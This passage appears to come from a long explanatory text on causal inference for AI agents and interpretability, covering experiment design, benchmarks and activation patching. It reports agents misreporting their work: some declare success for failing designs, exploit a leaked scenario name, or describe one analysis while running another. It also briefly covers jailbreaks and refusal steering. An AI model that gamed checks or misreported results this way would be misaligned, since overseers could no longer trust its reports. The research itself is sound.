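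Nobody knows the true effect in most real studies, so the researchers tested the audit by planting flaws. They wrote a short study that reported good evidence on all eleven points, then introduced one flaw at a time. The first test was too easy, because a keyword detector caught every flaw by finding its search phrases in the planted sentences. The researchers then deleted whole sections or rewrote them in the natural style of a flawed paper. ARGUS caught 8 of the 11 new flaws, and the keyword detector caught 2. GPT-4o caught all 11 when it received the full text for each requirement instead of searching for passages, which is practical for a short text.

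Real papers were harder for ARGUS, which answered "unknown" about 40 percent of the time across 26 economics papers. In five papers that two people had also assessed, ARGUS completed 33 assessments and rated the risk higher than the people did in 25 of them. A reader could use such an audit to decide what to check in a paper, but not as a verdict on it. The audit is also based only on the evidence that a paper reports, and the parallel trends assumption can fail even in a study that reports every recommended test.

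### A checklist for an agent's causal analysis

1. Find the estimand, and confirm that someone fixed it before the agent saw the results. If the agent later dropped patients or changed the comparison group, the estimate answers a different question.
2. Ask where each important assumption came from, including the arrows that are missing from the graph. If the model suggested it, look for a study or an expert who can support it.
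3. Go through the control variables. Each should be there to block a particular path, and none should be an effect of the treatment or a collider. Then ask someone who knows the subject what the data leave out.
4. Compare the code with the stated design, since an agent may describe one analysis and run another.
5. Rerun the analysis with neutral variable names, then with a fixed amount added to every treated outcome. The estimate should ignore the names and rise by that amount.
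6. Run the agent several times on the same instructions and look at the worst answer as well as the typical one.
7. Delete the column for a major confounder, tell the agent that nobody measured it, and see whether it still claims to identify the effect.
8. Try the whole procedure on simulated data with a known effect, and count how often the 95 percent intervals contain it.
9. Get a log of every analysis the agent tried, including those it discarded.
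10. Ask for a negative control and a sensitivity analysis, and have a person judge whether a confounder strong enough to overturn the result is plausible.

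## Checking a claim by experiment and under new conditions

An agent's analysis could pass every check on that list and still leave several causal graphs that fit the observational data equally well. An experiment can often decide between them, because they may predict different results when someone sets a variable's value.

### Choosing an experiment

Suppose X is the activity of a gene, Z is the level of a protein and Y is how fast a cell grows, and the only independence in the data is between X and Y given Z. Three graphs fit, and they differ about what else would change if a laboratory set one of the variables:

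| Graph | Set X | Set Z | Set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Z and Y change | Y changes | Nothing else changes |
| X ← Z ← Y | Nothing else changes | X changes | Z and X change |
| X ← Z → Y | Nothing else changes | X and Y change | Nothing else changes |

Setting the protein level would distinguish all three graphs. Setting the gene's activity would show only whether the top graph is right.

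Researchers can compare experiments by calculating how much each would reduce their uncertainty on average. If graph g has probability p(g), the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g)

An experiment's expected information gain is H before the experiment minus the average H after it, weighted by the probability of each result. If the three graphs are equally likely, H is 1.58 bits, and setting Z would reduce it to zero. Setting X has a one in three chance of identifying the top graph. Otherwise, it leaves two equally likely graphs, for which H is 1 bit. The expected gain from setting X is therefore about 0.92 bits.

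The experiment with the largest gain isn't always the best one to run. If earlier studies had made the top graph 80 percent likely and the others 10 percent each, the gains would be 0.92 bits for Z and 0.72 for X. A laboratory that could alter the gene far more cheaply than the protein might then sensibly start with the gene. If it only needs to know whether altering the gene changes growth, setting X answers that directly, and it doesn't need to distinguish between the other two graphs.

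These figures assume that every experiment gives a clear answer. Suppose the experiment on X would detect a real effect 80 percent of the time and show a false one 5 percent of the time. If the graphs started out equally likely, finding no effect would lower the probability of the top one from 33 percent to about 10 percent, not to zero. A drug that lowered the protein but also slowed growth by another route would mislead the laboratory too.

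With more variables, it helps to randomise several in the same experiment. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved in 2005 that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find the causal graph of N variables, if there are no loops or hidden common causes, the data are perfect, and each experiment can randomise any number of variables. For 16 variables, five experiments are enough, whereas randomising one variable at a time can take 15.

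*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution at almost no cost. In mathematics, an AI system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. An AI scientist in biomedicine can usually run far fewer tests, so it needs to be good at choosing them.

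### A game with hidden causes

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In its simulation, the agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts, such as the engine, wing and antenna. A hidden structural causal model determines which drones survive bad weather and enemy attack. The agent can send out 200 drones in at most ten batches. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining the choice. The simulator tests the design on a fleet of 1,000 drones.

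There are 14 scenarios, and each contains at least one trap. In the antenna scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, and bad weather can destroy the antenna:

weather → antenna works → enemy detects drone → drone lost, and weather → enemy detects drone

The agent sees damage only on drones that came back. Suppose storms destroy half of the antennas, and 80 percent of drones without an antenna survive, compared with 50 percent of drones with a working one. These invented figures leave out the weather's direct effect on detection. Of 1,000 drones, 400 come back without an antenna and 250 come back with one, so 62 percent of the survivors have lost their antennas. An engineer who saw only the survivors might conclude that the antenna needs more protection. But if a stronger antenna broke only 20 percent of the time, overall survival would fall from 65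 to 56 percent. If a weaker one broke 90 percent of the time, survival would rise to 77 percent.

An experiment can reveal the trap if it is large enough. If the agent sent out 100 drones with the strong antenna and 100 with the weak one, it could expect a difference of 21 points with a margin of error of about 13. If it divided the 200 drones among ten designs, the margin for comparing any two would be about 29 points, and the same difference could easily be indistinguishable from chance.

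The other family of scenarios contains a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference affects both how high the drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude correlates strongly with survival but does not cause it.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 language models, with three runs per scenario. The table compares two of the best with some simple alternatives:

| Design | Drones surviving |
|---|---|
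| Best possible, depending on the scenario | 78–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the top model | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort | 67.8% |
| Language models analysing ten random trials | 57.5% |
| Every part equally well protected | 52.7% |
| Random | 52.0% |
| Starting design, unchanged | 49.0% |

The best possible rate is a demanding standard because it comes from someone who knows the equations. Anyone who had to learn them from 200 drones would probably fall short too, so the gap of at least 10 points isn't all due to poor reasoning.

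The reports are stronger evidence against the agents. Only 5 to 7 percent of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. Other counts in the paper are higher. For example, 24 percent of the sessions in which models worked as agents showed at least the beginnings of causal reasoning and some experimental evidence, but even that group received only about 8 percent of the available credit. Language models did the grading, and their grades for causal reasoning agreed only moderately. In the altitude scenarios, only two runs came close to the best possible survival rate, and neither received any credit for explaining why.

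A correct explanation also helped a design keep working. Among designs with survival rates of 75 to 85 percent in the trials, those whose mechanism was explained in the agent's report averaged 3 points higher in the final fleet than in the trials, while the others averaged 4.5 points lower. A decline is expected when an agent picks whichever small batch did best, because the best result is usually due partly to luck.

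When Chen and colleagues corrected survivorship bias by balancing the historical records so that they no longer overrepresented particular survivors, the agents' average survival rose from 63.8 to 72.5 percent. Models that received all the data at once and submitted a design in a single turn gained slightly less. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this is because an agent misled by the records chooses trials that reinforce the mistake.

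The designs the agents tried also show where the agents went wrong. In about 10 percent of the antenna runs, the agent found a good, low setting for the antenna and then submitted a much higher one. In one such run, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70 percent survival with a setting of 5 but submitted 10. In 74 percent of the antenna runs, the agent tried at most two settings for some part, which Chen and colleagues also count as a failure. That figure is harder to interpret, because a controlled experiment holds most parts fixed while varying one.

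More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8 percent at its normal setting, 67.8 at high and 65.4 at the highest. Running the models inside a coding agent raised scores by about 7 points on average for the five models tested that way.

An agent can score well for reasons other than good experiments. The simulator's interface originally revealed each scenario's name, and agents from 13 models repeated it in 20 to 62 percent of their final reports, depending on the model. In those trials, knowing the name raised survival by 18.5 points on average. One agent inferred from the name alone that conditions would change between the trials and the final deployment. Chen and colleagues removed the leak before collecting their main results.

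The newest models in the comparison include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their successors may do much better, as GPT-6 Astra did on Leban and colleagues' hard exam. But that exam supplied the data and a description of the causes, so it did not test whether a model can choose its own experiments.

### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also run sensible experiments, get a correct result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found this with agents studying a simulated particle detector, which sits in ice and records flashes of light from passing muons and electrons. The agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could distinguish the two kinds of particle.

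They can. Part of a muon's track sends light straight at the detector, so many of its photons arrive almost together, while light from an electron is more spread out. A good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one:

f(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons), with W ≈ 1 nanosecond

Three of the five agents that received only the research question computed something similar but used a window that depended on the event. They took the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own duration. The averages from their data were:

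| Measure | Distance from detector | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the first part of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share in the first part of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Share in the first nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

At 10 metres the agents' measure does separate the particles. The agents claimed this was because electrons produce a sharper burst of early light, but the last row shows that muons do. The measure works because electrons produce many more photons. With more photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the event's duration and leaves most of the others in its first quarter. The agents had the data to discover this, but none of the three calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first nanosecond.

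A wrong explanation matters most when conditions change. Someone who believed electrons always produce the sharper burst would expect the measure to keep working at 25 metres, where it fails.

An agent may correct a user's mistake but fail to correct its own, as another agent did. Its instructions falsely stated that electrons have the larger share of early photons, and it rejected this after looking at the data. It then chose a worse measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times, and defended it with claims that its own results contradicted. For example, it claimed that the muon's geometry alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but it had measured a standard deviation of 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

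Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 20 times, five times with each of four sets of instructions, and ran two other models eight times in total:

| Model and instructions | Runs with a right result and a wrong mechanism |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, research question only | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five required steps, including a challenge to its own conclusions | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formula for the good measure supplied | 0 of 5 |
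| Claude Opus 4.6, partly false background supplied | 1 of 5 |
| Two other models | 3 of 8 |

The study shows that agents can make this kind of error, but not how often they do. With 4 cases in 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent, and with 3 in 8 it runs from about 9 to 76 percent. These ranges apply only to one task and this mix of instructions. If all 20 runs had started from the research question alone, the total might have been much higher.

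Eulig proposes a simple check, retesting the claim under neighbouring conditions. If an agent tries a measure at 10 metres and claims that it works at every distance, someone should try it at 25. This catches claims that go beyond the conditions the agent tested, without anyone needing to know the right answer. For the remaining cases, Eulig recalculated the correct measure from the agent's data. Together, the two checks caught all seven errors, but these were runs in which Eulig had already identified the errors. A laboratory looking for something new would not know which measure to recalculate.

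A rerun can also fail for lack of data. At 25 metres the detector catches only about four photons per event. Even the good measure gave 0.43 for muons and 0.42 for electrons across about 500 events of each kind, a difference within the margin of error. A failed rerun counts against a claim only if the rerun had enough data to detect an effect of the claimed size.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

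Researchers cannot always rerun an experiment under new conditions. A hospital may want to know, without running a second trial, whether a drug that worked in a trial elsewhere will work for its own patients. Transportability is the study of when a causal finding from one setting can be applied to another without repeating the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim developed its general theory.

Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in mild cases and 2 points in severe ones, and 80 percent of the trial's patients had mild cases. The average effect was

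0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 points

At a second hospital, only 20 percent of patients have mild cases. If the drug has the same effect there at each level of severity, its average effect will be

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points

The trial could be perfect and its average would still be about three times too high for the second hospital. In general, with an asterisk for probabilities in the new setting, the reweighting formula is

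P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The trial gives P(y | do(x), z), the chance of recovery with and without the drug at each level of severity. The second hospital needs only P*(z), the share of its cases at each level of severity, which it can get from its own records.

To find out whether the formula applies, we can add the setting to the causal graph, with an arrow from it to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two places. Here the graph is

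setting → severity → recovery ← drug

The formula is valid if the drug doesn't affect the variables in Z and, after we remove any arrows into the drug, Z and the drug together block every path from the setting to recovery. In this graph, severity blocks the only path. As with the back-door criterion, the missing arrows are assumptions that need support from outside the data.

Reweighting by severity alone would be wrong if the hospitals also differed in something else that affects recovery. If the second hospital's patients were older, and the drug worked less well in old people with equally severe illness, an open path would run from the setting through age to recovery. Reweighting by age and severity together would fix this, but it is possible only if the trial recorded both.

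It can also be wrong to reweight by a variable that merely looks different in the two places. Suppose the second hospital has the same kinds of patients as the trial, but its doctors call a case severe much more readily:

setting → severity label ← true severity → recovery

The label is a collider, so holding it fixed opens a path between the setting and recovery. The true average effect at the second hospital would still be 16.4 points, but reweighting by the label would give an estimate of 5.6.

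A third case is a variable that the treatment changes. Suppose the drug works only by bringing a marker of inflammation back to normal, and nothing else affects both the marker and recovery. Patients with a normal marker recover 80 percent of the time and others 40 percent. In the trial, the marker returned to normal in 60 percent of patients on the drug and 20 percent of the rest, so the drug raised recovery by 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points. But the drug makes no difference among patients with the same marker level, so reweighting those comparisons would give an effect of zero at any hospital. The right formula uses P*(z | do(x)) instead of P*(z). If the marker returned to normal in 30 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of the others at the second hospital, the effect there would be 4 points. A short trial there measuring only the marker could supply those two percentages.

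Reweighting can't make up for results that the experiment didn't collect. A trial that excluded children can't be used to estimate the effect in children without an assumption about how the effect varies with age. Similarly, Robin's results came from cultured cells, so reweighting them can't produce an estimate of the effect on eyesight.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory, an enzyme system in the DNA of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude discovered the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic compares it to CRISPR,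 which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, one agent planned and ran each task and another reviewed it, with no human input. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found the enzyme system while pursuing a side question. Looking at raw DNA near an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see repeats "by eye", then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

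The finding involves several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A row of repeats lies next to the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences show it |
| Cells turn the row into distinct short RNAs | Laboratory tests, and published data in which these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of one phage's RNA |
| The enzyme acts on these RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system does something for the phage | Unknown |

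The top two claims describe what is there. They are useful, and anyone with the sequences can check the first, but they don't establish what the enzyme does. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes its evidence as "suggesting" an enzyme system directed by a set of different RNAs. That would be a causal claim, and no intervention supports it yet. Constantin reports that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active.

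Gene position is a reasonable clue, because genes that work together often lie close together. But related phages also inherit their gene order from a common ancestor, so two genes could stay side by side even if neither affected the other. Abundant RNA is also only a clue, since a cell can make a lot of an RNA that the enzyme never interacts with.

Biologists could test the causal claim by changing one part of the system at a time. They could alter the enzyme so that the cell still makes it but it can no longer copy RNA. If DNA copies of the short RNAs disappeared after the change, the enzyme's copying activity would be responsible for them. They could also change the sequence of one of the repeated units. If the RNAs direct the enzyme, its products or targets should change to match. To find out what the system does for the phage, they could delete the system and measure how well the phage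 infects bacteria. If the phage did equally well, it might still need the system in a different host.

MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that the announcement angered some biologists. One made a similar point in a widely shared post, which the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. The post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out what the system does is harder and, in the critic's view, the real discovery. The objection is right about function, but it is a weaker challenge to the preprint's conclusion that language models can notice anomalies and "initiate" biological discoveries, which is more modest than the headline on Anthropic's announcement.

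Whether Claude found the system independently is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports an objection from a University of Copenhagen expert. He said that he and his colleagues had told Claude about their own research, and that the new finding matched it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) identifies him as Mario Rodríguez Mestre. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations, which the company denies.

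Whether Mestre's conversations with Claude contributed is a counterfactual question about whether the agents would have reported the repeats without them. The transcripts show an agent examining DNA and recognising a pattern, but a model that had learned from the conversations might produce much the same transcript. Better evidence would come from repeating the search with a version of the model whose training data ended before the conversations began. If that version also found the system, the conversations were not necessary. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model may also be less capable, and agents given the same task can follow different side paths. Another test would be to plant in a database equally unusual repeats that nobody had discussed, and count how many the agents found. That would measure their general ability to notice such patterns,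 but not show how they found this one.

### Requiring agents to try to refute their findings

One proposal would require agents to try to refute their own findings before reporting them. For the enzyme system, this might involve the experiments above, since each could give a result that counts against the causal claim. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' game needed such a requirement, because in 39 sessions they declared success for designs whose measured survival was well below the winning threshold.

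An attempt to refute a claim is useful only to the extent that it would be likely to succeed if the claim were false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a true claim passes a test 95 percent of the time. Passing raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to only 51 percent if false claims pass 90 percent of the time, but to 83 percent if they pass 20 percent of the time. An agent free to choose its own test could satisfy the requirement with one that its claim was bound to pass, such as repeating the 10-metre measurement at 10 metres.

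Eulig's experiment provides a little evidence about what happens when agents must question their own conclusions. This was one of five required steps, and none of the five agents given these instructions defended a wrong mechanism. But four of them gave up on a timing measure and relied instead on the number of photons or a statistical combination of variables, so they avoided a false explanation largely by not offering one. The instructions also required tests at 10, 20 and 25 metres, and this wider range of conditions may have helped more than the self-criticism.

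A second agent would help as a critic if it tended to make different mistakes from the first. Three of Eulig's agents, all running the same model, independently chose the same misleading time window, so another copy of that model might well have approved it. A critic built on a different model, or a person who knows the field, would be less likely to share the error. It would also help to let the critic choose the test and write down, before seeing any results, which outcome would count against the claim.

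In Zitnik's proposal for linking hypotheses and experiments in a continuous cycle, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and the AI system records which hypothesis each result tests. When the experiments are attempts to refute a claim, the record has to include the tests the claim failed. If a false claim has a 20 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one, and an agent that reported only a passed test would appear to have strong evidence for the claim.

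## Testing causal claims about what happens inside an AI model

Biologists will have to alter living phages one part at a time to find out what the enzyme system does. Experiments inside a neural network are much easier. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number it computes, change any of them, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They can also repeat the test on exactly the same input.

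A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the activations of the layer before. With two layers between input and output, the equations are

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a neural network's computation is already a structural causal model in which only the input X is random. The network's code specifies the causal graph, so nobody has to guess it, and the computation contains no hidden confounders.

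But people rarely want to know about single activations. McCalla and colleagues found that describing a patient as Black or White could change a language model's diagnosis. To explain why, someone would have to find which activations carry information about race and what the later layers do with it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe a network's internal computation in terms people can understand.

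### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Researchers often test their methods on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", written g, measures how strongly the model favours the right answer.

Ablation removes one component of the model. The component might be an attention head, which moves information from one word's position to another's:

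1. Run the model on the sentence and record g.
2. Run it again, but set the head's output to zero, or to its average over many other sentences. Let the later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the two values of g. If it falls from 3 to 1, the head contributes to the right answer on this sentence.

Some attention heads never output zero in normal use, so when setting a head's output to zero lowers the model's score, part of the fall may come from putting the model in an abnormal state. Replacing the output with its average is usually milder. An unchanged score can also mislead. Suppose two heads both pass on the name "Mary", and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, although together they produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes reports of this "hydra effect", in which removing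 an apparently important component leaves behaviour unchanged because other pathways do the same job.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the saved one.
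4. Calculate how much of the original behaviour returns:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_original − g_corrupted)

If g is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 75 percent. The head therefore carries enough information to restore most of the preference for "Mary".

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction. To make a model refuse more requests, for example, a researcher might do the following:

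1. Collect the activations h at one layer for requests that the model refuses and for requests that it answers.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v = average(h when it refuses) − average(h when it answers).
3. On new requests, replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
4. Compare how often the model refuses at different values of α, including negative ones, and when pushed equally hard in a random direction.

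Patching inserts values that the model produced on some real input. Steering with a large α can produce activations that no input would cause, and the model's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

### What evidence about refusal supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model refusing requests to show what kind of claim each of Pearl's levels of evidence can support: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

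| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
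| Counterfactual | When a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at the level of association often comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a layer's activations. An accurate probe might work for the same reason as a barometer. If an earlier layer detects a dangerous topic, that could affect both the activations under study and, by a separate route, the refusal:

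activations ← dangerous topic → refusal

The activations would then predict refusal without affecting it. Joshi and colleagues cite a case where a probe was highly accurate, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Suppose instead that steering raises the refusal rate on 200 known jailbreaks from 40 to 95 percent. This shows that the direction affects refusal on those prompts. But a new kind of jailbreak might act on a later layer or through a parallel pathway, and the steering might then have no effect.

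To answer a counterfactual question, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one set of activations changed and see whether the model refuses. But Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims in the field currently unverifiable. The problem is most obvious when a claim is about a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had classed the request as dangerous, a researcher has to know which activations represent "dangerous" and what values they would have taken.

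Many researchers look for such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person or a language model then names each feature. According to Joshi and colleagues, a good name predicts when the feature will be active, but that is only an association, and such names can score well even for random structure. The data also limit which concepts researchers can separate. If every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, a feature for "positive" will look the same as a feature for "film".

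### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some claims concern a whole computation. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we think it works out a + b first. The proposed algorithm is a small causal graph with one intermediate variable:

s = a + b, then y = s + c

To test this, we choose some activations that might hold s. We run the network on (4, 5, 6), save those activations, and insert them into a run on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, the same swap replaces s = 3 with s = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this an interchange intervention and notes that it is also called activation patching.

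A result of 12 would be less impressive than it seems. These are the outputs we would get if the activations held various other things:

| What the activations hold | Inserted from (4, 5, 6) | Inserted from (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 52 |
| b + c | 12 | 61 |
| The final answer | 15 | 70 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The numbers 4, 5 and 6 are each 3 more than their counterparts 1, 2 and 3, so swapping any pair's sum adds 6 to the output. Telling the pairs apart requires a less regular input. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

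Causal abstraction is the relation that these tests look for. It requires a map τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

The algorithm must therefore match the network after interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Two systems could both add three numbers perfectly but still fail this test because one first computes a + b and the other first computes b + c.

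A network can spread a variable across several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons that hold u = s + c and v = s − c, and it outputs u. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the input (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 on (4, 5, 6). Copying u from the second run into the first changes the output to 15, and copying v leaves it at 6, so neither gives the expected 12. To change only s, we can convert the two neurons into s = (u + v)/2 and c = (u − v)/2, replace s with 9, keep c at 3, and convert back. The neurons then hold 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

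A reversible conversion of this kind is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. In earlier work, researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results. The algorithm fitted after the space of activations was rotated. An automated search found the rotation by adjusting the map until the swaps gave the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the search optimises the map to pass the test, a good score may partly reflect the map's flexibility.

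### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two layers of three neurons between input and output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this in simple steps, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
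- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, while both intermediate steps in the second formula are 0.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them.

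| Search | Explanations that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Logical readings of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Matches between neurons and the two algorithms | 159, including some for each algorithm |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. The true numbers of circuit readings are higher because the search left out the largest circuits.

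In the earlier example of a gene, a protein and cell growth, an experiment could distinguish between graphs that fitted the same observational data. In an AI model, the tests already include interventions, and the graph of the neurons is known. The ambiguity is in how to translate neurons into the variables of an explanation, because many translations pass the same tests.

One objection is that we can learn little about language models from networks with a dozen neurons. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only its last few layers. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

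An explanation can be useful without being the only one if a researcher just wants a way to change the model's behaviour, since a test can confirm that the change works. It is less reassuring if the aim is to disable a dangerous behaviour permanently, because when two separate circuits can each produce the behaviour, a correct account of one does not reveal the other.

Sometimes it is enough to know that two models work in the same way, without knowing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour being studied. They then measure whether one model's activations are as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. A score of 1 means that the models are indistinguishable by this similarity measure.

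They tried this on models built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Some models sorted the list and others looked for duplicates by counting. Scores averaged 0.43 between models that sorted in different ways and 0.01 between models that sorted and models that counted. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other and much higher within each family, which fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. A high score between a small model and a larger one therefore gives some reason to apply findings from the first to the second, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they share.

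### When any network matches any algorithm

The alignment map for the adding network was linear, meaning that it only multiplied activations by fixed numbers and added them up. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The theorem has five conditions:

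1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks. They also prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second condition almost surely holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are still random.

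The adding network shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose the network never computes a + b. The second condition guarantees that a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from a layer's activations. The map can then put a + b = 3 in one slot and store enough information in another to recover the input. After the swap, the first slot holds 9, and the map has to turn both slots back into activations. The third condition guarantees that some activations make the network output 12, so the map can produce those, and the network passes the test even though the map did the addition.

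Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent, even though their weights were random and they could not do the task. In a smaller network with random weights, a flexible map reached over 80 percent on the task of comparing two pairs.

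Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score for the largest Pythia model only late in training, roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. This suggests that linear maps are more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may contribute part of the answer.

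The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a limited number of examples may not be enough to find it. In one experiment, accuracy stayed near 50 percent even with a flexible map, apparently because the map was not flexible enough. In another, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general.

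### Explanations that have to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and also that a network "implements" an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map connects them. In principle, such a map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because an explanation should also help people predict what the system will do in untested situations.

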